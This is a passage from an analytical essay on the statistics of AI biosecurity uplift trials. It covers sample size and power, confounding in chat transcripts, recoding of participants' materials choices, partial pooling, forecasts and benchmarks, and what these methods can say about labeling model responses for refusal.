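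The same thing happens when researchers add questions but not people. Imagine a trial in which everyone answers every question once, half of them with AI. Let N be the number of people and Q the number of questions, so that there are N × Q answers. The estimated uplift has a variance of roughly:

(variance between people)/N + (variance between questions)/Q + 4σ²/(N × Q)

"Variance between people" means how much the AI's benefit differs from person to person, and "variance between questions" means how much it differs from question to question. Here σ² is the variance of the luck left in each answer. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points between people, 20 points between questions and 40 points for luck. Multiplying the standard error by 2.8, as before, gives these minimum detectable effects:

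| People | Questions | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 17 points |
| 10 | 200 | 11 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | 9 points |
| 40 | 40 | 11 points |
| 40 | 200 | 6 points |
| Unlimited | 40 | 9 points |

With ten people, the trial can't reliably detect an uplift smaller than 9 points, however many questions they answer, because AI might happen to help those ten unusually much or little. The real limit is slightly higher, since the multiplier of 2.8 is slightly too small for a sample of ten. Recruiting more people runs into a similar limit if there are only 40 questions. If the researchers treated the 40 questions as fixed, they would calculate an MDE of 14 points for ten people instead of 17, which would be correct for those questions but too low for similar ones.

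When people and questions vary about equally, Judd and colleagues advise enlarging whichever sample is smaller. They note that studies in one area of psychology averaged 80 participants but only 12 items. The Scale AI and SecureBio researchers had the opposite problem. Ten people answered most of the questions, so adding ten people would probably have helped more than adding ten questions.

The researchers did make good use of their ten participants. Judd and colleagues show that a study gains power if participants answer different questions, because the same amount of work then covers more questions. With only one or two people per question, the researchers covered 206 questions without asking anyone to answer them all, but they learned almost nothing about any one question.

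### Recording how far people get

Measuring outcomes more finely also gets more information from each participant. Some of the benchmarks ask people to pick every correct statement from a list, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, the researchers also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct. People with LLMs needed fewer changes on all three of these benchmarks.

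Participants also had to submit their best guess every 30 minutes. These guesses help show when LLMs help, but they add little to the effective sample size because people often repeat the same guess. If successive guesses have a correlation of 0.8, three of them give about as much information as 1.2 independent answers.

Hong and colleagues had a stronger reason to want finer outcome measures at Active Site, because few people finished the harder laboratory tasks. Only 13 of 153 succeeded at RNA quantification. In a success rate, the other 140 all count the same, although some never started and others failed at the final step.

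In their breakdown of four tasks into 22 steps, the LLM arm led on 21, all except finishing molecular cloning. But the steps depend heavily on each other. Anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so if more people in one arm start a task, that arm will tend to lead at every later step too. The 22 comparisons are more like four, one for each task, and even those aren't independent, because the same 153 people did all four tasks. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent coin tosses, in which case the LLM arm would lead on at least 21 about once in 180,000 trials.

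The result also depends on where researchers draw the lines between steps. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had chosen one intermediate milestone for each task:

| Task | Reached milestone, internet arm | Reached milestone, LLM arm | Difference at milestone | Difference at completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% | 10.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% | 4.9 points | −2.8 points |
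| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% | −0.2 points | 6.3 points |
| RNA quantification | 9.2% | 18.2% | 9.0 points | 3.8 points |

None of the milestone differences is significant. Ten people in each arm reached the milestone for virus production, but the step analysis used a lower cut-off for the same measurement, which put the LLM arm ahead. The lower cut-off was reasonable, since 14 people in the LLM arm completed the task but only ten reached its milestone, which was supposed to be easier. With the original cut-off, the LLM arm would have led on 20 steps instead of 21.

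### One odds ratio for every step

Hong and colleagues then analysed the furthest step that each person reached. They used an ordinal model, which takes account of the order of the steps without assuming that they are equally difficult. For each step k in a task, the model is:

log odds of reaching step k or beyond = aₖ + b × (1 with LLMs, 0 without)

The number aₖ reflects how hard it is to reach step k, and b is the effect of LLM access. Each task has only one b, which amounts to assuming that LLM access multiplies the odds of reaching every step by the same amount.

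If that assumption is right, a small trial can provide much more information under the model. The information about the odds ratio is proportional to 1 − Σp³, where p is the share of people who stop at each stage. Suppose 8% of people finish a task, half never start, and the rest are split equally among three stages in between. The information is then 0.87 for the five stages, compared with 0.22 if researchers only count who finished. Recording the stages therefore adds about as much information as having four times as many participants. If half of the participants finish, it adds only around 15% more information, so recording stages helps most with hard tasks.

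For the four tasks at Active Site, the statistical model gave probabilities between 81% and 96% that LLM access improved progress. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. When the model's prior assumptions have little influence, a probability of 96% corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.04, and 81% to about 0.19.

The assumption that a single odds ratio applies to every step is doubtful for molecular cloning. The LLM arm was ahead at the early steps and slightly behind at the end, where incorrect sequences from the models may have held people back. Averaging over the steps could therefore give a positive effect even if LLMs didn't help anyone finish. A developer who cares about finished work would have to analyze the last step separately, losing the extra precision that comes from combining steps.

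Finer outcomes still can't show which of the models' answers helped, because a difference at any step reflects all the LLM answers people had received up to that point. Suppose more people in the LLM arm start molecular cloning. The models may have explained cloning well. But the LLM arm also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average, which would have left more time for cloning. Refusing questions about cloning would reduce the difference if the explanations had caused it, but not if the extra time had.

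Comparing only the people who reached a certain step doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 40 of 100 people in the internet arm reach a step and 20 complete it, while 60 of 100 in the LLM arm reach it and 24 complete it. The completion rate among those who reached the step is 50% in the internet arm and 40% in the LLM arm. The LLMs may have helped 20 weaker participants get that far, some of whom then got stuck, so the lower rate doesn't show that the LLMs gave bad advice about this step.

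### From question sets to labels

The alternating design comes closer to providing the evidence needed for a label, because participants lost access to LLMs for one question at a time. Apart from carry-over, the 23-point gain on the Virology Capabilities Test must come from help people received while working on virology questions. Repeated measurement can therefore support estimates for a whole question set or type of task, but a developer has to make several assumptions to turn such an estimate into a label for a topic.

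The questions have to resemble the requests the label would cover. Benchmark designers choose questions for reasons such as difficulty and ease of grading, and real users may ask about different things. The participants also have to resemble the people the developer is worried about. Most of the people who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour, and some of the study's participants had experience testing language models.

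Another assumption is that a refusal reduces accuracy as much as losing all LLM help on a question. A model that refuses to troubleshoot a virology experiment may still define a term or summarise a paper, so a refusal would probably reduce accuracy by less than 23 points. The last assumption is that accuracy on questions carries over to practical work, but the results at Active Site suggest that much of the benefit can be lost in the laboratory.

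The study also can't reliably rank topics. The gain on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test was 31 points, 8 more than on the Virology Capabilities Test. If the AI's benefit varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the made-up trial, a comparison of 40 questions with 60 has an MDE of at least 11 points, however many people answer them. The 8-point difference could easily come from which questions happened to be in each set. The ranking also reverses if one compares ratios, because scores rose about fourfold on the pathogen test and more than fivefold on the virology test.

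The study provides almost no evidence about single prompts. If one person answered a right-or-wrong question with LLMs and another answered it without them, the measured effect could only be a gain of 100 points, a loss of 100 points or zero. Testing all 60 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test with 98 people in each condition, enough to detect a 20-point effect, would take 11,760 attempts. At 90 minutes per attempt and the study's rate of $28 an hour, wages alone would cost about $490,000, and the results would apply only to those 60 prompts.

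## Can chat transcripts from a trial label individual responses?

Trials built on question sets provide little information about any single prompt, but chat transcripts from a long trial may provide more. In Active Site's trial, the 77 people in the LLM arm each sent an average of 23 prompts a day over about 37 sessions, or roughly 65,000 prompts in total, and the researchers kept the logs. If someone could work out which replies led to success, a developer could label replies individually.

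Reusing these records also makes practical sense because the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Transcripts can show the models' replies and, together with laboratory notebooks, what people did next. But a refusal label depends on what people would have done without a particular reply, which transcripts don't record.

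### 65,000 prompts from 77 people

The trial recorded a pass or fail for each person on each task, not for each reply. With 77 people and five tasks, the LLM arm produced 385 results, so on average about 170 prompts share each result. In molecular cloning, only 12 of the 77 results were successes.

The design effect leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an analyst takes one task and attaches each person's result to all 850 or so of that person's prompts. Each person's prompts then share one result, so the correlation is 1 and the design effect is 1 + 849 × 1, or 850. Dividing 65,000 by 850 brings the number of independent observations back to about 77. An analyst who treated the prompts as independent would calculate standard errors about 29 times too small (roughly the square root of 850).

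Random assignment doesn't help compare one reply with another. It made the LLM arm comparable with the internet arm, but people in the internet arm received no LLM replies. Any comparison between people who did and didn't get a certain answer has to be made within the LLM arm, where participants chose what to ask, when to ask it and which model to use. Two people with the same question could easily have got different answers, because participants used models from several companies and gained access to GPT-5 partway through. Hong and colleagues report that 41.7% of the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) involved OpenAI's models, 32.6% Google's and 25.7% Anthropic's.

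### Who receives an answer

People who receive an answer differ from people who don't, and those differences can affect success whether or not the answer helps. In a laboratory trial, this confounding can make a useless answer look valuable or a valuable one look harmful.

Suppose 80 people in a trial have AI access, and the AI's answer to a question about a late step in the task is useless. Half of them reach that step, and all 40 ask the question and get the answer. Of those, 20 finish the task. The other 40 people never reach the step, so none of them finish. The success rate is 50% among people who received the answer and zero among people who didn't, but the same 20 people would have finished if the AI had refused to answer.

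Comparing only the 40 people who reached the step can make a useful answer appear to reduce success. Suppose 20 of them run into trouble and ask for help, while the other 20 manage by themselves. This time the answer raises success among people in trouble from 10% to 25%, so five of them finish instead of two. Of the 20 who had no trouble, 15 finish. The transcripts would show 25% success with the answer and 75% without it.

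Differences in participants' skill also make it hard to judge individual responses. According to METR's account, a trial measures a model's capability together with participants' ability to use it. Someone who is good at solving problems may write clearer questions, get better replies and also do better lab work. At Active Site, people who scored higher on the nonverbal reasoning test were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

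Analysts can adjust for test scores, but the researchers gave the test at the end of the study, only 127 of the 153 participants took it, and it covers only one kind of ability. Adjusting for progress is harder, because earlier replies may have caused some of it. Comparing people who had got equally far leaves out whatever the earlier replies did to get them there. Without that adjustment, people who were already ahead make the later replies look useful. Statisticians have methods for treatments that change over time, but these require a record of everything that affected both who asked and who succeeded, and chat logs omit factors such as how healthy a participant's cells looked that day.

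### Did heavier users do better?

Hong and colleagues made one comparison within the LLM arm, testing whether people who used more tokens per session were more likely to succeed at cell culture. An increase of one standard deviation in token use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the 95% interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73 (p = 0.34).

About 69% of participants in the LLM arm succeeded at cell culture. If an average user succeeded at that rate, the estimate implies about 75% for someone whose use was one standard deviation above average, with an interval from 61% to 86%. The data are therefore compatible with heavy users doing much better than average or somewhat worse. Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, so a few very heavy users may also have strongly influenced the estimate.

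Hong and colleagues say the result "argues against a simple dose-response relationship" between LLM access and success, and suggest that people may need more prompting skill than they picked up in four hours of training. They may be right, but the result is weak evidence because participants chose how much to use the LLM, whereas researchers assign the doses in a drug trial that studies dose. Participants who were struggling may have used it more, which could have hidden a real benefit. More motivated participants may also have used it more, and their motivation could have made the benefit look larger than it was.

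The number of images people uploaded didn't predict success either (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52). But the published image counts cover only OpenAI's and Google's models, because the researchers couldn't export files from Claude, so someone who sent images only to Claude would appear to have sent none.

Even a precise result about tokens would be of little use for labeling responses. A token count doesn't distinguish a question about cell culture from one about cloning, and a long wrong answer raises the count more than a short correct one.

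### One decision, coded twice

Someone has to read particular answers to learn about them. According to METR's account, one of the unsolved problems of running such trials is how to go through hundreds of pages and notice where the models gave wrong advice. A specialist who spent two minutes on each of the 65,000 prompts and its reply would need more than a year of full-time work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a more selective approach. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND reconstructed participants' timelines and read transcripts from the parts of molecular cloning done on a computer. They looked closely at one decision, which of the supplied materials to use. Later success depended on this decision, it required no manual skill, and the researchers could check it against participants' laboratory notebooks. They expected LLMs to be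 good at it if users supplied enough context.

In the original coding, 60 people in the LLM arm requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 finished the task, so the other 44 seemed to have chosen correctly and then failed at the bench. This fitted the view that novices mainly lack hands-on skill.

But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were correct. The notebooks showed what each person had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time.

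| Stage reached in the LLM arm | Original coding | Recoded from notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the correct materials | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | – | 29 |
| Finished the task | 12 | 12 |

By this count, 27 people used the wrong materials and four more used the right materials with the wrong method. That leaves 17 people, instead of 44, who had a workable approach and still didn't finish.

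The number who finished is the same in both columns because staff had tested the finished samples directly. The error was in an intermediate step, where the researchers had counted a request for materials as a choice. Under the original rule, someone who requested everything on the list would have passed.

Errors of this kind weaken the usual argument for recording finer outcomes, because it assumes that the records for each subtask are accurate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* argues that differences are easier to detect in tasks and subtasks, where success rates are closer to 50%, than in the core sequence, where one or two lucky people can change the result. Active Site accepts that subtasks are less direct proxies for finishing the whole sequence.

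Here the records were poor enough to hide a large effect. The original coding caught only 4 of the 27 people who used the wrong materials, so it missed 85% of the errors. The true rate of correct choices among people who requested materials was 33 out of 60, or 55%. Imagine that the true rate in the internet arm was 35% and that the coding missed the same share of errors there. The recorded rates would have been:

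LLM arm: 55% + 0.85 × 45% ≈ 93%

Internet arm: 35% + 0.85 × 65% ≈ 90%

A true difference of 20 points would have appeared as 3 points. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 93 people per arm with accurate records but about 1,330 with these records, and the estimate would still be far too small. If LLM users also tended to request longer lists of materials, the coding could have created a difference where none existed.

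Hong and colleagues found that the two arms requested correct materials at similar rates. Since that finding is also based on requests, it is little evidence that LLMs made no difference to people's choices. It had seemed inconsistent with their finding that the models often recommended incorrect sequences and reagents. Both could be true because, as the notebooks show, people could request the right materials among several others and still use the wrong ones.

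### What correct advice would have changed

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' mistakes may partly explain the low uplift, and that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, similarly says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

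This account of how advice could have gone wrong is convincing, but it doesn't establish how many more people would have finished with correct advice. Of the 29 people who had the right materials and a workable method, 12 (41%) finished. With so few people, the 95% interval is wide, roughly 26% to 59%. The other 31 people who requested materials might have finished at a similar rate with correct advice, or they might have failed later for other reasons.

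If all 31 would have failed anyway, correct advice would have left the number of successes at 12, or 16% of the LLM arm. If they would have succeeded at the same 41% rate, the arm would have had about 25 successes, or 32%. The internet arm's success rate was 18%, so LLM access with correct advice on this decision would have lowered success by about 3 points under the first assumption and raised it by about 14 under the second. The transcripts and notebooks are consistent with both assumptions.

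Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the hands-on stage "could be as high as 41%", and that nobody can know whether people with the wrong materials would have made some other error. Those people may have been less likely to succeed, since choosing correctly may itself be a sign of skill or persistence. But 41% isn't a strict upper limit, because some of the 29 may have found the right approach only on their last attempt, with little time left to repeat it. Someone who got correct advice in the first week could have tried several times.

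The same difficulty arises when no people are involved. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests models' plans for cloning with a simulator that reports the first error that would stop a plan from working. According to the paper, this doesn't show whether the later steps would have succeeded, and how often an error appears depends on which approach a model chooses. Similarly, an error may be common in transcripts only because many participants asked about that step.

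Even the direction of a refusal's effect is uncertain. If a model gives a wrong answer that people believe, refusing might send them to a website with the right one and make them more likely to succeed. In the trial, 14 people in the internet arm finished cloning, compared with 12 in the LLM arm. That small difference could easily be chance, but it is also what we would expect if bad advice had caused a few people to fail. Labeling every reply on a dangerous topic as harmful would ignore this possibility, as would giving extra weight to replies that people followed closely.

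Rodriguez and colleagues also tested 2026 models, which no longer made several of the consequential mistakes that the mid-2025 models had made and handled poorly written prompts much better. The researchers suggest that future trials could therefore find greater uplift. This is reasonable, since better advice would remove an obstacle that stopped many people before their bench skills mattered. But the tests measured the models' answers, so they can't show how many novices would follow the better advice or finish the task with it.

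The result about prompts is also evidence of confounding in the original trial. If the 2025 models needed well-written prompts, the people who received correct answers were disproportionately those who could write such prompts. Comparing their success with everyone else's would attribute the effects of the users' ability to the answers.

### The case for description over power

The researchers behind the Los Alamos pilot make the fullest argument for studying what people do instead of testing whether the arms differ. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they argue that formal hypothesis tests don't make sense because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They want studies to explain how uplift happens.

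Their ideal study divides a protocol into segments. For each segment, researchers would record the number and type of mistakes and whether participants finished in time. Several observers would independently take notes on how participants use the AI, without guessing what the participants are thinking. The team considers these notes as important as the success rates.

They also recommend letting people attempt each segment even if they failed the one before. Their own pilot didn't do this, so it had almost nothing to compare on the third day. If everyone in both arms could attempt the last step, researchers could compare the arms there without selecting only the people who got that far. This would help locate uplift within a protocol, but it still wouldn't separate the effect of one reply from that of another.

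The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis is good evidence for the team's view. In a trial with 77 LLM users, reading the notebooks showed that the original coding counted the wrong thing. Recruiting ten thousand people and keeping that coding would have made the count very precise but would not have corrected the error.

The argument from variation between people is weaker. Researchers assign people at random because people differ. Greater variation means that a trial needs more participants or will have a wider confidence interval, but it doesn't make the comparison meaningless. Difficulty in measuring success is a problem for description too, as the miscoded materials show.

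The team offers its own rule for choosing a sample size. Researchers would estimate the probability that a would-be attacker gives up after a failed attempt, then divide one by it to get the number of people with AI access. A very determined attacker who gives up after 1% of failures would call for about 100 people. The reasoning seems to be that this attacker would make about 100 attempts, so researchers should look for successes that occur about 1% of the time. Using a method with that success rate, the attacker would succeed before quitting about half the time.

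If 1 in 100 people succeed at a task, a group of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one success, and a group of about 300 has a 95% chance. But seeing a success doesn't show that the AI caused it. If AI made no difference, a single success would be equally likely to fall in either arm, so one success among 100 people with AI and none among 100 without it would be no more informative than a coin toss. Estimating how much more often success occurs with AI takes far more people than observing one rare success.

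Observations can still narrow the search for labels. If nobody in a trial received a certain kind of answer, or nobody acted on it, it can't explain any of the trial's successes. But if none of 77 participants benefited from that kind of answer, up to about 4% of similar people still could, and experts might use answers that novices ignored.

After watching early volunteers in the pilot struggle with a model's false descriptions of laboratory equipment, the team also suggested that models might refuse to give specific instructions for operating common equipment. The observation showed a point where people depended on the AI, which a comparison of success rates could have missed. But the bad instructions confused the volunteers, so a refusal might have helped them by sending them to the manual. The team didn't measure how many people would fail without such instructions, or how many students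 and technicians would lose legitimate help. The suggestion is worth testing, but the effect of these refusals could be positive, negative or close to zero.

In the longer term, the team proposes using a few large trials to find "exactly where and how uplift is occurring" and then turning those points into benchmarks for new models. The reanalysis did something similar by testing newer models on one decision from the trial. It could identify a decision where people went wrong, but not how much correct advice would have raised success. Finding where uplift occurs requires comparing people with and without help at each point, which again requires statistical power.

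## What can pooling and outside evidence add?

Transcripts can't make up for a trial's small size, but researchers can also estimate several tasks together, combine separate trials, or draw on forecasts, benchmarks and expert ratings. Pooling tasks makes the estimate of average uplift more precise. It helps much less with estimating the differences between tasks, which matter most for refusal labels. Experts can rate categories as narrow as a developer wants, but a trial of realistic size can check little more than whether their ratings are right on average.

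### Pulling noisy estimates together

Suppose a trial finds that AI access raises success by 20 points on task A and by nothing on task B, and each estimate has a standard error of 8 points. A researcher could take both estimates at face value, or assume that the true effect is the same on both tasks and use the average, 10 points. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each estimate part of the way towards the average:

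pooled estimate = average + w × (task's own estimate − average)

w = τ²/(τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error and τ (tau) is the standard deviation of the true effects across tasks. Each estimate stays close to its own data when tasks differ a lot (large τ) and moves most of the way to the average when the data are noisy (large s).

| Assumed τ | w | Task A | Task B | Standard error of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
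| 0 points | 0 | 10 points | 10 points | 5.7 points |
| 4 points | 0.2 | 12 points | 8 points | 6.2 points |
| 8 points | 0.5 | 15 points | 5 points | 6.9 points |
| 16 points | 0.8 | 18 points | 2 points | 7.6 points |
| No pooling | 1 | 20 points | 0 points | 8.0 points |

Even complete pooling lowers the standard error only from 8 points to 5.7. Doubling the number of participants would do the same.

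Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, recommend partial pooling as an alternative to correcting for multiple tests. A correction widens the intervals without changing the estimates, while partial pooling moves the estimates towards each other. Pooling makes a developer less likely to overreact to one lucky result, but it also shrinks the differences the developer wants to find. If τ is 4 points, the estimated gap between tasks A and B falls from 20 points to 4.

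### Active Site's pooled estimates

Hong and colleagues used partial pooling after the Active Site trial because so few people had finished the harder tasks. They fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing the LLMs' effect to vary between tasks and skill to vary between participants.

| Outcome | Risk ratio without pooling (95% interval) | Risk ratio with pooling (95% interval) | Probability that LLMs helped |
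|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) | 77.8% |
| A hypothetical further task | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | 85.5% |

The pooled intervals are credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the model and its starting assumptions are right.

Slightly fewer people finished the core sequence in the LLM arm, but the pooled estimate favors that arm because it gives weight to its better results on four of the five tasks. Pooling also made the interval about half as wide on a ratio scale, which would otherwise have required nearly four times as many participants.

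The gain depends on the model, which Hong and colleagues chose after seeing the data. They compared four versions by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Versions that allowed for participants' skill scored −309.0 with pooling and −310.8 without, far better than the roughly −364 for versions without skill (higher is better). This strongly suggests that people differ in skill but gives only slight support for pooling the tasks. The choice of model made little difference to the average effect, but it changed the estimates for individual tasks, which a developer would need for labels.

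### Why five tasks are a poor guide to a sixth

A developer may want to apply the pooled result to a category that the trial didn't include. The uncertainty then depends heavily on τ, and five tasks provide very little information about it.

A rough calculation from the trial's published counts leaves τ, the spread of true effects across tasks, uncertain. The observed odds ratios range from 0.82 for cloning to 1.79 for cell culture. Chance alone would usually produce more variation than this, so the simplest estimate of τ is zero, which would mean that LLMs help equally with every task. But the 95% interval for τ extends to about 0.8 on the scale of log odds ratios. At that value, the true odds ratios for most tasks would lie between about 0.3 and 7.

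Estimates of variation often come out as zero when there are few studies, according to *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), a paper on combining genetic studies. Statisticians can prevent this with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before they look at the data. But with few studies, the exact form of the prior may become crucial because there is too little data to outweigh it, according to *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020). The paper also notes that statisticians haven't agreed on how to choose a prior.

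The next table shows what different values of τ would imply for a new task. It treats the five tasks as independent, although the same people did them all.

| Assumed τ | 95% interval for the odds ratio on a new task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 4.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 to 8.1 |

The trial's data are compatible with all four rows. Hong and colleagues say their upper limit likely rules out effects larger than 2.62-fold on a typical task. That may well be true, but the claim depends partly on their "weakly informative" priors. A more cautious assumption about how much tasks differ would have raised the limit.

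The calculation also assumes that the new task resembles the other five. A category that a developer picks because experts consider it unusually dangerous isn't a typical task, so the average of the other five may be a poor guide to it.

The genetics researchers could choose their prior well because other studies had already measured many similar relationships between genes. Uplift researchers have no comparable collection of past results.

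### Combining separate trials

Building such a stock would mean combining trials, as medical researchers routinely do. Ten trials with 75 people per arm, all measuring the same effect, would have a combined minimum detectable effect (MDE) of about 7 points, compared with 23 for a single trial. If the true effect varied between trials with a standard deviation of 10 points, the MDE for the average would be about 11 points. It would still be about 9 points if every trial had unlimited participants, because ten trials are a small sample of the possible tasks and settings.

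To combine results, researchers need an effect and a standard error from every trial, on a common scale. They also need the trials to have similar tasks, participants and comparison groups, or enough trials to estimate how much differences in these matter. Vaccaro and colleagues say that AI companies' incompatible tasks, grading criteria and reporting practices prevent meaningful comparison. Anthropic, for example, described the uplift among ten chemists as "moderate" but published no effect size.

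*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, compares the Active Site trial with the study of novices on eight biology benchmarks and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their participants, time limits and safeguards, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the type of work. The review also describes the benchmark study's odds ratio of 4.16 as "4.16 times more accurate". Anyone who entered that figure into a meta-analysis as a risk ratio would overstate the uplift.

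Vaccaro and colleagues propose placing tasks on a common map by their characteristics. Researchers would then test whether results on one task predict results on similar ones before extending the results to dangerous tasks. Such a map could help identify trials worth combining, but they suggest requiring a proxy task to explain only a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks.

Medical researchers who study rare diseases also have to work with a few small trials. *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (2016) recommends using outside information about how much trials differ, if that information is solid. A drug at least stays the same from one trial to the next, whereas AI developers keep replacing the models that uplift researchers test.

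### How quickly results go out of date

According to METR, companies launched four frontier models during the Active Site trial. Participants gained access to GPT-5 for roughly the last 12 of the 39 sessions and to Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. Even this one trial therefore measured the effect of a changing set of models.

The trial began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have long since superseded. Models from 2026 avoid several of the cloning mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues documented, so uplift may have grown more in cloning than in cell culture, where the older models already gave usable instructions. If so, a ranking of topics by uplift can go out of date along with the average uplift.

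METR's account proposes running trials perhaps twice a year, and more often later, to check the benchmarks that developers can run on every new model. This schedule makes sense for monitoring total uplift if developers can still tighten safeguards after a release, but it would produce too little data for fine labels. Detecting a 2-point marginal effect takes 19,600 people across two arms, which would take about 65 years at 300 people a year.

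Models would also keep changing in the meantime. Suppose a trial with 75 people per arm is run every six months, and the true uplift typically changes by 5 points between trials. The older a trial is, the less weight it should then get. Even with the best weighting, an endless series would provide only as much information as about 2.2 trials of the current model, and its MDE would stay at about 15 points.

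The internet arm's results should go out of date more slowly, and METR considers this baseline for novices one of the trial's main contributions. If later trials reused it, they would need fewer participants. But the comparison would no longer be randomized, because the old control group and the new AI users would have been recruited separately.

### What forecasters got wrong

Forecasters can give an opinion on any category, including ones that no trial has tested. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report how well 77 people predicted the Active Site results when asked by the Forecasting Research Institute. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

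| Group | Median forecast, internet arm | Median forecast, LLM arm | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters were the most accurate. This is true of the success rates, but the effect matters more for refusal labels. The virologists' medians imply a ratio close to the pooled estimate of 1.32, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists' match could easily be a coincidence, since there were only 17 of them and the ratio of two medians isn't the same as a forecast of the ratio. The survey doesn't establish whose judgement of effects to trust.

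A much larger collection of forecasts gives some reason for optimism. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, as they did for Active Site, but their average forecast was quite predictive of the actual effect. Experts in the field were no more accurate than other forecasters, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

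A developer could therefore ask many people to forecast the effect of refusing each category, average their answers and scale them down. But people's success at predicting which social-science treatments work doesn't show that they can tell which of ten biology topics matters most to a would-be attacker. Nobody has measured the marginal effect of refusing each category, so the forecasts can't be checked.

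Agreement between forecasters can also be mistaken for knowledge. After learning the trial's result and seeing each other's forecasts, 65 of the original forecasters made new predictions. Their median forecast for the LLM arm in a 2026 repeat was 7%, and the middle half of forecasts lay between 6% and 7.5%. Yet the original result, 4 successes among 77 people, is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 13%. Many forecasters had probably anchored on that same noisy result.

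Forecasts may be more useful for linking uplift to harm, which no trial can measure. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to suppose that a later trial found 25% success with LLMs and 5% without. Under that assumption, the forecasters' median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### What benchmarks can and can't replace

Benchmarks already give much finer detail than trials. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces BioBasicsBench, which tests how well AI agents interpret raw data in 100 routine laboratory tasks. A developer can run such a benchmark on every new model and look at the results for each task separately.

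But a benchmark without human participants doesn't measure what people can do with the model. According to METR, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet novices who had o3 in the Active Site trial were no more likely than the control group to finish the core sequence. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks may overstate how much a novice can get out of a model because experts write the questions in technical language.

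Vaccaro and colleagues want to use past trials to translate benchmark scores into uplift:

uplift = β₁ × (benchmark 1) + β₂ × (benchmark 2) + …

Once researchers had estimated the β coefficients, they could predict a new model's uplift from its scores and reserve human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. This could help when older trial results go out of date. But estimating the coefficients would require many comparable trials with different models, and the public trials are few and hard to compare.

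The formula would also predict only total uplift. Predicting the marginal effect of refusing a category would require trials that had measured such effects. METR also says that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains, which makes it even harder to tell which kind of knowledge produced the uplift.

Low scores may be more informative. If a model gets almost every question in a category wrong, even with expert prompting, its answers probably don't help people much. A developer could use low scores to decide which categories can wait, at least until the next model.

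### Calibrating ratings on a small trial

Expert or model ratings can be finer still. A developer could ask experts or a model to estimate how much refusing each prompt in BioTIER would reduce users' success. However, experts disagree, and a model's ratings may be systematically wrong. Prediction-powered inference uses a small number of real measurements to correct predictions that are easier to obtain.

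Suppose raters estimate the effect of refusing each of 100 categories, and their average answer is 3 points. Researchers pick 20 categories at random and measure the real effects in trials. For those 20, the ratings average 3.2 points and the measured effects average 1.2, so the ratings are about 2 points too high. The corrected average for all 100 categories is 3 − 2, or 1 point:

corrected average = (average rating of all categories) + (average of measured effect minus rating in the tested categories)

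*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced this approach and showed how to calculate valid confidence intervals with it. The corrected average has no systematic error, however bad the ratings are, but bad ratings can make it noisier than an average of the measurements alone. A later version, PPI++, therefore gives the ratings less weight when they correlate poorly with the measurements.

PPI++'s creators said it always improves on using the measurements alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *No Free Lunch* that this isn't true in small samples, because researchers have to estimate the correlation between ratings and measurements from the same few measurements. When the data follow a bell curve, PPI++ helps only if that correlation is above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of measurements. With 20 measured categories, the correlation has to exceed about 0.24.

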